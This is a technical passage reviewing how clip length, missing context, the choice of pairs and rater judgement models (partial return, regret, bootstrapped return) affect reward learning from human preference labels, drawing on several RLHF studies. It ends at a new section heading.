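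Raters may also give too much weight to the end of the clip. The Myopic rater, for example, puts about 90% of the weight in a 50-step clip on the last 22 steps and almost none on the first. With 100-step clips, its preferred clip comes from the better policy 62% of the time, compared with 76% for a rater who weighs every step equally. Lengthening the clips further does not help, because the extra steps get hardly any weight.

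The Myopic rater's memory is probably too short to simulate people watching short videos. At the speed of Mu and colleagues' clips, 22 steps last about two-thirds of a second, and people can remember more than that. The value of 0.9 also applies per step, so the rater's memory covers less time when the environment runs at more steps per second. A memory defined in seconds would simulate people better.

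Longer clips are also more likely to mix good and bad moments. The instruction to prefer the upright robot is easy to follow when one robot stands for the whole 1.5 seconds and the other lies on the floor. In a ten-second clip, one robot may run well and then fall, while the other gets up slowly and starts to walk. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the rater adds up the good and bad moments in each clip. A person may instead decide that a fall outweighs everything else, or judge by how each clip ends. Such a rater can give the same answer every time and still prefer the clip with the lower partial return.

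Shortening the clip has risks too. In Q*bert, an agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues thought this might be because short clips of the game were confusing. The theoretical analysis in *SP3O* identifies another source of error if raters judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it. When a clip lasts one step, a mistaken expectation has its full effect, and collecting more labels does not remove the error. A longer clip reduces this effect, but for the same amount of viewing the system gets fewer labels and its estimate varies more.

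### Whether anyone has measured the effect of length

Researchers often say that long clips are hard to judge. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, give this as their reason for using short clips, though they focus on labels from a program with access to measures such as the true reward. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, call choosing the best length challenging and suggest that raters might adjust it as they work. Neither paper uses measurements of human raters to support the claim that long clips are hard to judge.

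Mu, Metcalf and their colleagues measured human accuracy or agreement but did not compare clip lengths. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared seven lengths, from 1 to 20 steps. Longer clips led to much better results in some of its comparisons and made no difference in others. However, a program labelled every pair according to a fixed model of preference, so no rater could get tired or forget the beginning of a clip. The experiment shows how much a learning algorithm can gain from longer clips if the rater judges clips of every length equally well.

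A simple way to measure how consistently a person labels clips is to show them some clips twice. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), a study of video classification, showed an annotator 20 of 100 clips a second time without saying so, at least 20 positions later. Researchers could do the same with pairs of agent clips at each length, but 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. If a rater gives the same answer on 18 of 20 repeats, their true rate of consistency could plausibly be from 70% to 97%.

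Some researchers now use vision-language models, which take video or images together with text, to judge recordings. These models don't get bored, but they can be biased. *PlaylistEval* (2026) asked models and people to choose between two answers to a question about very long videos. The models tended to favour an answer because of its position, whereas the people did not. The people saw key moments that another model had selected, so the result does not show how reliably they would have judged the full recordings.

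*NextMotionQA* (2026), a test of how well such models understand human movement, leaves out clips longer than about 120 seconds on the assumption that current models cannot perceive them reliably. That limit is far longer than the one or two seconds that human raters usually see. A model that can follow two minutes of video may still miss a brief stumble, so a designer who wants to use a model as a rater needs to check its labels against known returns at each clip length.

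## Choosing which clips to pair when raters lack context

Even an attentive rater can misjudge a clip, because most clips start in the middle of an episode and don't show what the agent has already done. A robot arm moving away from a door may have just opened it or missed the handle. It can also be unclear which stage of the task the agent has reached. Some facts never appear in the video. For example, the standard reward functions for simulated robots penalise large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching the robot cannot see the torques.

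The instructions for the Atari games told raters to ignore what happened before the clip, so it didn't matter if one agent had more lives left or had reached a more advanced level. If the agent was already dead when the clip started, raters had to treat the clip as average play. If the clip might include a frame of the agent dying, it was "definitely bad". Starting a clip one frame earlier could therefore change its rating from average to bad.

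### The Q*bert result

Christiano and colleagues' agent failed on the first level of Q*bert, a game in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour and must avoid enemies and the edge. To explain the failure, they conjecture that short clips may confuse human raters, but they report no test of longer clips.

An agent trained on synthetic labels learned more slowly than one trained on the true reward, but eventually performed almost as well. The synthetic labels also came from 25-step clips, so clips of that length contained enough information for a rater that reads the reward directly. This fits the idea that people lacked context. However, the paper gives other reasons why human labels did slightly worse on most of the games: raters made mistakes, contractors judged differently from one another, and labels were concentrated in parts of the training. Any of these could have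 contributed to the failure in Q*bert.

Christiano and colleagues also remark that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare because they give more context than single frames. They give no measurements, and a designer can't tell from a comparison with single frames whether three seconds would work better than 1.7.

### When one agent starts in a better position

Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it is upright and 0 for each step it is on the floor, and a rater compares two 50-step clips. In clip A, the robot stands for 45 steps, then falls and spends the last five on the floor. In clip B, it starts on the floor, gets up and stands for the last ten steps. The partial returns are 45 and 10, so an accurate rater prefers A, even though the robot ends A in a worse position than it started and ends B in a better one.

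This label still helps fit a reward function. It trains the network to predict more reward for standing than for lying down, which gives the agent a reason to get up. The instructions for the four-legged Ant relied on this effect by telling raters to prefer the upright robot, and to compare speeds only if both robots or neither were upright. But the label doesn't show whether the robot in B got up well or badly. It also lowers the predicted rewards for B's steps, including the useful ones, until labels on other pairs correct them.

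If the rater prefers B for its recovery, the label causes a bigger problem. The Bradley–Terry formula treats the preferred clip as the one that probably had the higher partial return, so the label pushes the network towards predicting higher reward for time on the floor.

People seem to take changes in the agent's position into account. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, people learned how a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid awarded money, then compared clips from it. The researchers analysed 1,812 labels from 50 people. They measured how each clip changed the state value, which is the return expected from a state onward under the best policy. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip with the better change in state value from start to end, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

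Raters' tendency to favour improvement can partly make up for a clip's poor start, because a clip that starts badly has more room to improve. However, the test combined the start and end values, so it can't show how much the start alone mattered. The participants also knew the rewards and could see the whole map, which gave them more context than someone watching an unfamiliar robot for a second.

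### Comparing clips from different stages

Many tasks have stages. To open a window, a robot arm has to grasp the handle and then pull it. *STAIR* uses the term "stage misalignment" for pairs whose clips come from different stages, such as an arm reaching for the handle in one clip and pulling it in the other. The paper argues that people find such pairs harder to judge, and that their answers give little information about what to do in either stage.

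The first claim draws on event segmentation theory, the cognitive science theory that people divide what they watch into separate events. The researchers did not measure whether raters took longer or made more mistakes on misaligned pairs.

They support the second claim with a mathematical argument. Suppose a task has 100 stages with five possible actions in each. Ranking the five actions within every stage takes about 690 error-free comparisons, while ranking all 500 combinations of stage and action takes about 3,770. These figures are a worst case, because an agent needs only the best action at each stage, not a full ranking. If raters always prefer the later stage, pairs from different stages give no information about which actions are better, and only about 0.8% of random pairs come from the same stage. The problem is much smaller in a task with two equally long stages, where half of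 random pairs come from the same stage.

To check whether people favour some stages of an episode, the researchers labelled 20 pairs of clips themselves for each of several robot-arm tasks. The clips lasted 20 steps, or about one second, and came from a trained policy that finished the task within 100 steps. The researchers tended to prefer the clip that started later in the episode. Their instructions may partly explain this, because they described the goal as a window in "a clearly open position". A late clip can match that description even if the arm does nothing useful in it. The researchers also knew the purpose of the experiment.

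### How *STAIR* selects pairs

The method estimates how far apart two clips are in the task without anyone having to define the stages. It starts with a distance between two states, x and y:

$$d(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid y)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ measures how likely the current policy is to be in state y after starting from x, with earlier arrivals counting more. If $p(y\mid y)$ is 0.2 and $p(y\mid x)$ is 0.1, the distance is log 2, or about 0.7. If $p(y\mid x)$ is only 0.002, the distance is about 4.6. A neural network learns these distances by classifying whether two states come from the same episode or different ones.

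For two clips, *STAIR* averages four distances: between the two starts, between the two ends, and from each clip's start or end to the opposite point of the other clip:

$$D=\tfrac14\left[d(A_{\text{start}},B_{\text{start}})+d(A_{\text{end}},B_{\text{end}})+d(A_{\text{start}},B_{\text{end}})+d(A_{\text{end}},B_{\text{start}})\right]$$

The last two terms favour clips that each stay within a single stage. The method then scales D to between 0 and 1, does the same for U, the disagreement between several reward networks about which clip the rater will prefer, and selects the pairs with the highest scores:

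$$\text{score}=(2-D)(0.1+U)$$

A close pair with D = 0.1 and U = 0.5 scores 1.14. A distant pair with D = 0.9 scores 0.66 at the same disagreement (U = 0.5), but 1.21 if U is 1. The method can therefore still choose clips from different stages when the networks disagree strongly.

In a second human experiment, the researchers judged whether the clips in a pair came from the same stage. They looked at 50 pairs per task, with clips of 50 steps, or about two seconds, and did not know which method had chosen each pair. They judged that pairs from *STAIR* matched more often than pairs from PEBBLE, an earlier method that selected pairs by disagreement alone, though the paper gives the shares only in a graph. The result supports the distance measure, but the experiment did not collect preferences, so it can't show that matching pairs lead to better labels.

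The policy results come from synthetic raters. On a door-opening task with 500 labels, agents succeeded 52% of the time with *STAIR* and 20% with PEBBLE. With 2,000 labels, the rates were 78% and 29%. With 10,000, *STAIR* reached almost 100% and PEBBLE reached 93%. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the results with 500 labels varied widely between runs.

These synthetic raters compared the true partial returns, so clips from different stages were no harder for them to judge. The improvement therefore came from more useful pairs, not easier judgements. People might benefit more, but experiments with synthetic raters cannot show this. Choosing matching pairs also did not stop wrong labels from harming performance. On a task in which the arm sweeps a block into a hole, success fell from 91% to 49% when the synthetic rater gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

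A designer could instead match clips by how many steps into the episode they start. This is simpler, but it did worse in the *STAIR* experiments. As the policy improves, the agent may reach the handle at step 30 instead of step 80, so clips that start at the same step can show different stages of the task.

### What same-stage pairs leave out

If both clips in every pair come from the same stage, the labels cannot show how much one stage is worth compared with another. Suppose the reward network mistakenly adds 1 to the reward for every step spent reaching for the handle. Both clips in a reaching pair gain the same amount, so their label cannot correct the mistake. The agent may then earn more by hovering near the handle than by pulling it.

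In a simulation in *STAIR*, same-stage pairs outperformed random ones, but the simulation couldn't reveal this problem because the agent moved to the next stage at every step, whatever it did. The full method is less prone to the problem because it still selects some pairs from different stages. A designer who pairs clips by stage should also include some pairs from different stages, so that the network can learn that finishing the task is better than preparing for it.

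Matching stages also does not guarantee equal starting positions. The researchers suggest that early in the training of a four-legged robot, their method may pair clips from before and after a fall, because the robot falls so often that the two states are close together. Such a pair again compares a standing robot with one lying down, although the researchers think this helps the agent learn stability.

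### Starting both clips from the same state

Pairs with the same start state remove the unequal start completely. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* shows what this changes for a rater who judges by regret, meaning how much a clip's actions reduce the return that optimal behaviour would have achieved. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}=V(\text{start})-\left[\text{partial return}+V(\text{end})\right]$$

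where V is the state value under the best policy. If both clips have the same start, V(start) cancels in the comparison. If both also run to the end of the episode, V(end) is zero, and the clip with less regret is the one with the higher partial return. When the clips stop earlier, their end states may still differ in value, and a rater may take that into account.

Wilson and colleagues used synthetic raters to compare pairs of clips that start from the same state, but this requires a way to put the agent back into a chosen state. Christiano and colleagues point out that in a complicated environment, an agent cannot reach most randomly chosen states. A simulator that can save its state avoids this difficulty because it can return to a state the agent has visited and run the policy from there again. The original run provides one clip and the new run provides the other. For 700 pairs of 50-step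 clips, this adds 35,000 simulation steps, a small number compared with the millions that training often takes.

Two clips that start from the same state may look almost identical if the same policy produces both, and raters label nearly equal clips less reliably. Using an older version of the policy for one clip would make them differ more. On a physical robot, someone would have to reset the scene by hand for every pair. Neither *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* nor *STAIR* compares same-start pairs with ordinary ones.

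### Showing the rater more

A designer can also keep the same pairs and play a second or two of earlier video before each clip, marked so that the rater knows not to judge it. This lead-in could show that the arm has already opened the door. With the invented labelling times used earlier, a one-second lead-in raises the time per label from 3.5 to 4.5 seconds and cuts the labels per hour from about 1,030 to 800. Raters may also judge the lead-in by mistake, for example by penalising a fall from before the clip began. The experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and *STAIR* did not include lead-ins.

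Making the clip a second longer takes the same viewing time and adds the extra steps to the partial return, but the new first steps lack context, just as the old ones did. Longer clips are also more likely to cross between stages of a task. In a 100-step task that changes stage halfway through, about 23% of randomly placed 20-step clips contain the change, compared with 96% of 50-step clips.

Displaying the agent's status on screen takes less time than showing extra video. The status could include whether a robot has picked up the object, how many lives remain or how much fuel is left. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea in the delivery game. It showed 39 people each clip's partial return, showed 43 people its regret, and gave 42 people no extra information. Nobody told the participants to use the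 numbers, but their labels followed the displayed measure significantly more closely than the control group's labels did.

A designer cannot copy this display, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward function. Still, the experiment suggests that people use what they see on the screen. For example, a fuel gauge may help them understand a clip of a car, but it may also lead them to prefer whichever car has more fuel, even if it drives badly.

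The reward network needs the same information as the rater. If people prefer slow driving only when fuel is low, a network whose input omits the fuel gauge receives contradictory labels for similar driving. Lead-ins cause the same problem when the label depends on an event missing from the network's input. Christiano and colleagues suggest using a network with memory when the reward depends on earlier observations. They also covered the score in their Atari games with a black box, because the network could have used it to work out the reward without learning the game.

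### Telling raters how to decide

Written instructions can settle common conflicts without adding video. The rule for the Ant gives every rater the same answer when one robot stands still and the other crawls quickly. But the designer has to decide in advance which outcome matters more, which amounts to writing part of the reward function by hand. A rule that puts posture first also means that the starting position determines many labels. Christiano and colleagues report no comparison of labels collected with and without the rule.

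Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the wording of the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" brought labels slightly but significantly closer to partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved labels slightly towards regret, but the change was not statistically significant. This question directs attention to the agent's choices, which should matter when one agent starts in a worse position. A designer can easily change the question, but the wording should match what the formula assumes. If the formula adds up step rewards, asking about decision-making may encourage raters to prefer clips with lower partial returns.

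## What happens after the clip ends, and how raters judge it

The wording of the question matters because people can judge the same clip in different ways. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to hit the wall but only scrapes it. The car loses reward only for touching the wall, so the first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second has a negative one.

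A rater who adds up the rewards within each clip prefers the car that is about to crash. The researchers suspect that most people would prefer the escape, though they did not test this pair on anyone. A slightly longer clip would include the crash, and that rater would then prefer the escape too. The clip length therefore affects how much of an action's result the rater has to imagine.

### Three ways to score a clip

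Researchers have proposed three main accounts of what a label expresses. Each one gives a clip a score and assumes that the rater's choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The first two scores are the partial return, $R$, and regret, which in this notation is $V^*(\text{start}) - [R + V^*(\text{end})]$. The third is

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = R + V(\text{end})$$

Lower regret is better, so the formula negates it. $V^*$ is the state value under the best policy. $V$ is the return the rater expects from the last state onward, correctly or not. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed bootstrapped return in this general form.

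Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. From a square n steps away, the best possible return is −n. The table shows the scores for three clips of two steps each.

| Clip | Start value | Partial return | End value | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: approaches, from 4 steps away to 2 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| B: moves away, from 4 steps away to 6 | −4 | −2 | −6 | 4 | −8 |
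| C: approaches, from 10 steps away to 8 | −10 | −2 | −8 | 0 | −10 |

Partial return is the same for all three clips, so it predicts a 50% chance of either choice in any pair. Between A and B, regret and bootstrapped return both predict that 98% of labels favour clip A, in which the robot approaches the goal.

A rater who judges by regret prefers clip C to clip B with a probability of 98%, because the robot in C made no mistakes. A rater who judges by bootstrapped return prefers B with a probability of 88%, because the robot in B is still closer to the goal despite walking the wrong way. The second rater therefore rewards a lucky starting position, which the first makes allowance for.

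The regret formula above assumes that actions have predictable results. When chance plays a part, the general version compares each action's expected result with that of the best action:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected return from taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and acting optimally from then on. Buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake under this formula even in a clip where the ticket wins.

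### What the labels can reveal about the best action

If a rater judges only the rewards inside a clip, the agent may not learn which behaviour is better. Suppose an agent can quit a task for a penalty of 10 or walk two steps to the goal. If each step carries a penalty of 4, walking is better because the total is 8. If each step carries a penalty of 6, the total is 12 and quitting is better. With one-step clips, a rater who judges by partial return and never errs prefers a walking step to quitting in both cases, so the agent cannot learn from the labels which choice is right.

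Two-step clips would solve the problem here, because they contain the whole walk. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* shows how to construct a similar task for any fixed clip length, by making the walk one step longer than the clip. A rater who judges by regret avoids the problem even with one-step clips, because the value of the state where the clip ends accounts for the rest of the walk.

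Chance causes a similar problem. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. The gamble gains 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and loses 0.5 on average if it is 9. A rater who judges by outcome ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whatever the prize. A rater who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

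Occasional errors make partial-return labels more informative. In the walking example, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters wrongly prefer quitting in 0.25% of comparisons when the penalty per step is 4 and in 1.8% when it is 6. With enough labels, one could infer the penalty from the error rate. The researchers consider it undesirable to rely on this, because it works only if people err in exactly the pattern the formula predicts.

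There is also a proof that if raters judge by regret and give unlimited labels for every possible pair of clips, any reward function that fits the labels perfectly has the same best policies as the true one. This makes regret an attractive way for people to judge, but the proof does not show that they do judge this way.

### What people preferred in the delivery game

The human labels in the same paper come from three-step clips of the delivery game. A van gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses 1 or 2 per move depending on the road surface. Coins add 1 point and roadblocks subtract 1. The researchers collected data from 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They removed 58 people for poor answers to a comprehension test and 35 more who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 people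 gave the 1,812 labels mentioned earlier, which cover 1,245 different pairs of clips.

The researchers then measured how well each account predicted labels they had not used to fit it. They used the mean cross-entropy loss over these labels, where lower is better.

| Account | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Fitted mixture | 0.548 |

The mixture gives separate weights to the start value, the partial return and the end value. It predicted the labels best, with weights of −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32. Scaled so that the partial return has a weight of 1, these become −0.53, 1 and 0.94. On the same scale, the weights would be −1, 1 and 1 for pure regret; 0, 1 and 0 for partial return alone; and 0, 1 and 1 for bootstrapped return with correct expectations.

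People therefore gave what was likely to happen after the clip almost as much weight as what happened in it. They adjusted for the starting position only about half as much as regret requires, which puts them roughly midway between regret and bootstrapped return. The weights describe the group as a whole, so some people may have adjusted fully for the start and others not at all.

None of the accounts predicted individual labels well. The mixture's loss of 0.548 means it typically gave the observed label a probability of about 58%, compared with 56% for regret and 54% for partial return. Ties are part of the reason, since no prediction can bring the loss on a tie below 0.693. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, changed none of the losses.

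The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, so the gap between the two might be smaller on randomly chosen clips. The clips were also only three steps long, in a game where reaching the destination is worth 50. Most of the van's possible gain or loss therefore lies outside the clip, which gives people a strong reason to think ahead. We can't tell from the data how much weight they would give the end value after a 50-step clip.

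Regret also produced better agents from few labels. The researchers split the human labels into training sets of equal size and fitted a reward function to each. The regret account led to near-optimal policies more often with sets of about 18 to 91 labels, and both accounts always did with about 180 or more. Partial return reached this level only after the researchers collected extra pairs to help it, including clips that ended after different numbers of steps. Without those pairs, its policies did worse than random movement.

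### When raters do not know the best action

Regret assumes that raters can recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. This assumption is somewhat doubtful in the delivery game, which the researchers designed so that bad moves are easy to spot but the best route is hard to find from most squares. Regret still predicted the labels better than partial return did, but the participants knew the game far better than a contractor knows an unfamiliar robot.

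The assumption probably becomes less accurate as the agent improves. Metcalf and colleagues' raters seemed to struggle once the Walker moved well. If a rater cannot tell a good gait from the best one, differences in regret between the clips will not affect the label.

A rater who is wrong about the best action causes more trouble than one who has no idea what it is. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the treasure, and the other shows it taking one step towards the left edge. A rater who wants the robot to reach the treasure, but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, prefers the step to the left. The robot knows that the grid does not wrap round. If it assumes that the rater also knows this and judges by regret, it can only explain the label by inferring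 that the left edge itself carries a large reward. It then goes to the left edge and stays there instead of going to the treasure.

Regret also takes a lot of computation. The best policy depends on the reward function, so the state values must be recomputed whenever training adjusts the rewards. In the delivery game, the researchers worked out in advance how a set of policies behaves, then used the best of those policies to approximate the values under each candidate reward function. They acknowledge that choosing a suitable set may be difficult in complex tasks.

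### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy deal with mistaken beliefs by learning two functions from the labels. One gives the step rewards, which represent the rater's goals. The other gives the value the rater expects from each state, which also reflects their beliefs. In the treasure example, the mistaken rater's labels produce a high expected value at the left edge but no reward there. The agent then discards the value function and trains on the rewards alone, using its own knowledge of the grid.

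The labels can separate the reward function from the value function because a state's effect on a clip's score depends on where it appears. A state in the middle of a clip contributes only its reward, while the last state contributes its expected value. If a rater likes clips that end at the left edge but is indifferent to clips that pass through it, the edge must have value even though it gives no reward itself.

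Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two conditions, some pair of reward and value functions reproduces all of a rater's choices between clips, and the reward function in any such pair expresses the rater's true goals. First, the rater's preferences about the endless future must follow some reward function. Second, the rater must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the first clip plus the future they imagine after it to the second clip plus its imagined future. The imagined future must follow fixed rules, and the clip can affect it only temporarily.

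They tested the method with two synthetic raters on a grid of 25 squares. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the grid wrapped round. From clips of length three, the method recovered the same reward function for both raters. It needed about 15,000 labels to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. At 3 to 5 seconds per label, a person would need between 12 and 21 hours to provide them.

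A neural network might need fewer, because this program could not apply what it learned about one square to its neighbours. The program also had the correct form of the choice formula, which makes the problem easier than it would be with people.

Larger expected values slowed learning because differences in value outweighed differences in reward. Pairs whose clips end in the same state avoid this problem because the end values cancel. The method learned faster with such pairs, especially when the values were large. A designer could look for clips that end in similar situations, such as with a robot arm back in its resting position.

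Marklund and Van Roy also analysed cases where the learning algorithm assumes one account and raters follow another. The table shows whether the algorithm would learn a reward function that matches the rater's goals if it had unlimited labels.

| How raters judge | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
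| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped account can also fit raters who judge by partial return, because it reduces to partial return when every expected value is set to zero. The regret assumption can fail with these raters. Suppose an agent in a good state can stay for a tiny negative reward or leave for a reward of zero, but leaving leads to a bad state where every step gives a reward of -1. With one-step clips, a rater who judges by partial return prefers leaving. An algorithm that assumes regret infers that leaving is the better decision, so the agent leaves.

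Bootstrapped return does best in the table, but the table does not cover the people in the delivery game. They gave the starting position about half the weight that regret predicts, whereas bootstrapped return gives it none. If a rater makes some allowance for the start and also holds mistaken beliefs, none of the three choices is sure to recover the right goals. Using pairs of clips that start in the same state would remove this problem.

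### What happens when a reward function includes expectations

Most systems still fit rewards as if raters judged clips by partial return. If raters think ahead, the learned rewards will include what they expect to happen after the clip. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analysed the shortest possible case, in which each pair shows two single moves from the same state, so the clips differ only in where they lead. With unlimited labels from raters who judge by bootstrapped return, the learned reward of each state equals its expected value plus a constant, and the algorithm learns nothing about which states are rewarding in themselves.

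Such a mistake can help an agent, as it did in Enduro when raters rewarded progress towards passing another car. Marklund and colleagues give an example where the same kind of mistake leads to the worst possible result. Their example has three states: a waiting state with no reward, a preparation state with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal state with a large reward. The agent must go through the preparation state to reach the goal. It then returns to the waiting state, where it usually spends a long time.

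Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the goal pays 50. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 49, or about 0.48 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the preparation state +1 instead of −1, because raters know it leads to the goal. Under the learned function, a full cycle earns 0.5 per step, while staying in the preparation state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there and never reaches the goal. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can earn.

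The error in the learned reward is only 2, in a task where the reward for reaching the goal is 50. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if the goal reward is large enough and the wait long enough. They expect the problem in other tasks where the agent can reach its goal only rarely but can stay indefinitely in a state that people regard as promising.

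Longer clips reduce the problem but do not necessarily remove it. According to Marklund and colleagues, the network learns a blend of reward and value from longer clips, instead of value alone. They don't measure how quickly the share of value falls as clips get longer. In the grid example, where each step gives a reward of −1, extra steps may not help at first. If one robot walks towards the goal and the other walks away, their partial returns stay equal until one of them arrives. Until then, only expectations about the future can explain why a rater prefers the robot that approaches. *SP3O* includes a similar end value when it calculates the best clip length.

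### Training raters to follow one account

A designer can train raters to judge clips the way the algorithm assumes they do, rather than change the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to calculate partial return in the delivery game and ten others to calculate regret. Both groups worked through an example and practised with feedback. A control group of ten learned only the game. The three groups then labelled the same pairs.

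Both kinds of training moved people's labels significantly towards the account they were taught. When the algorithm also assumed regret, regret training led to near-optimal policies more often than no training did. Partial-return training, however, led to poor policies, even though the raters followed it well. The researchers attribute this to information that partial-return labels leave out, such as a constant added to the reward at every step.

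In practice, nobody can train raters on the task's true reward function, because the purpose of the labels is to find it. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with new participants, who learned to judge clips in the delivery game and then labelled clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. Partial-return training carried over to the new game, but regret training did not. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. The researchers suspect that these participants were exhausted from learning a difficult calculation and then a new game.

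In the spaceship game, the untrained control group's labels fitted regret better than the labels of the group trained on partial return fitted partial return, so regret training had less room to make a difference. The researchers suggest asking people to judge decisions by intuition instead of calculating. Agents learned more successfully from both trained groups' labels than from the control group's, even though regret training had no significant effect on how well labels fitted regret. With ten people in each group, this could partly reflect differences between individuals.

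Changing the question had less predictable effects when chance played a part. In another version of the delivery game, tunnels sent the van to a random exit. One group of ten was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. The group's labels shifted slightly towards judging where the van ended up, but not significantly. They shifted significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck. A question specifically about decision-making did not produce a significant shift towards regret. A designer who rewords a question should therefore test how the new wording affects the labels.

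These experiments give little evidence on whether people allow for the starting position. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define a comparison as two clips with the same start state, so the value of that state cancels out. When actions have predictable outcomes, a shift towards regret is therefore also a shift towards bootstrapped return with correct expectations.

### Comparing whole episodes

When both clips begin in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and actions have predictable results, the start and end values that separate the three accounts do not affect the comparison. The preference then depends only on the episode returns under all three accounts.

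In the grid example, suppose both robots act optimally after their two-step clips. The robot in A reaches the goal after 4 steps in total and the robot in B after 8, so their episode returns are −4 and −8. The difference of 4 equals the difference in regret between the short clips. A rater who sees the complete runs can count the steps instead of having to work out how many remain after each clip.

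Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compared whole episodes for this reason. Their method uses preferences to correct a flawed, hand-written reward function. They wanted synthetic labels that resemble human ones, and the delivery-game data suggested that labelling short clips by partial return would not produce them. Labels based on regret would have been closer, but calculating regret took too much computation in their simulations of traffic, epidemics and diabetes treatment. With whole episodes from a common start, they could label by return without choosing between the partial-return and regret accounts.

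The argument does not fully cover the researchers' own experiments. Episodes lasted 100 steps in a small grid task, 192 in the epidemic task, 300 in the traffic task and 5,760 in the diabetes task. The diabetes episodes were too long for the computer's memory, so the researchers cut each one into three pieces of 1,920 steps. Two pieces from the middle of different episodes may start in different states, and the patient's condition at the end of a piece still affects what follows.

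The synthetic rater also discounted later rewards by 1% per step, so about 99% of the total weight in a 1,920-step piece fell on the first 460 steps. A label on such a piece therefore gives almost no information about how it ended.

When outcomes depend on chance, showing raters whole episodes removes only part of the disagreement between episode return and regret. If a reckless driver arrives safely and a careful one has an accident, return favours the reckless driver and regret favours the careful one.

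This also supports using whole episodes in simulations, where a program can add up 300 rewards accurately. The researchers did not ask people to judge runs of this length. For human raters, a pair of short clips with the same start state and the same end state offers the same protection when actions have predictable results. For example, both clips could show a robot arm moving from the same resting position to the same grip on a handle. The start and end values cancel, so the rater only has to judge how the arm got there.

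Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill used whole episodes, although a label on 300 steps gives little indication of which steps made the difference. They suspect that this made their results noisier.

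## Turning clip labels into step rewards and episode returns

Even a label on a 50-step clip doesn't show which steps mattered, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for every step. It then adds these rewards over an episode, which may be twenty times as long as any clip the raters saw.

### From labels to step rewards

Suppose many raters compare clips X and Y, and 73% of them choose X. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the partial returns gives

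$$R_X - R_Y = \log\frac{P(X \succ Y)}{1-P(X \succ Y)}$$

which is about 1 here. If each clip has 50 steps, this is a single equation with 100 unknown step rewards. One label from one rater provides even less, because it only makes a positive difference more likely than a negative one.

Each additional labelled pair adds an equation, and these equations share unknowns because the same kinds of step recur in different clips. In an environment with 20 kinds of step, 19 independent equations determine every step reward, except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length. A simulated robot hardly ever repeats a step exactly, so there are more unknowns than equations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used 700 labels to learn rewards for robot movement, and the labelled clips alone contained up to 84,000 steps. Learning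 from so few labels can work because a neural network tends to give similar rewards to steps that look similar, so a label on one stumble also affects the reward for other stumbles.

The calculation assumes that rewards add up, so two falls are exactly twice as bad as one. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the current step, so picking up a key earns the same amount even if the agent already has one. Finally, it assumes that timing within the clip doesn't matter.

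Two papers give reasons to doubt all of them. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) points out that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments, and that earlier events in a video can influence how they rate later ones. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) suggests that human memory is too limited for a person to judge every step independently and add up the results. It also notes that the agent's observations often omit facts that affect the reward.

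### Two steps that always occur together

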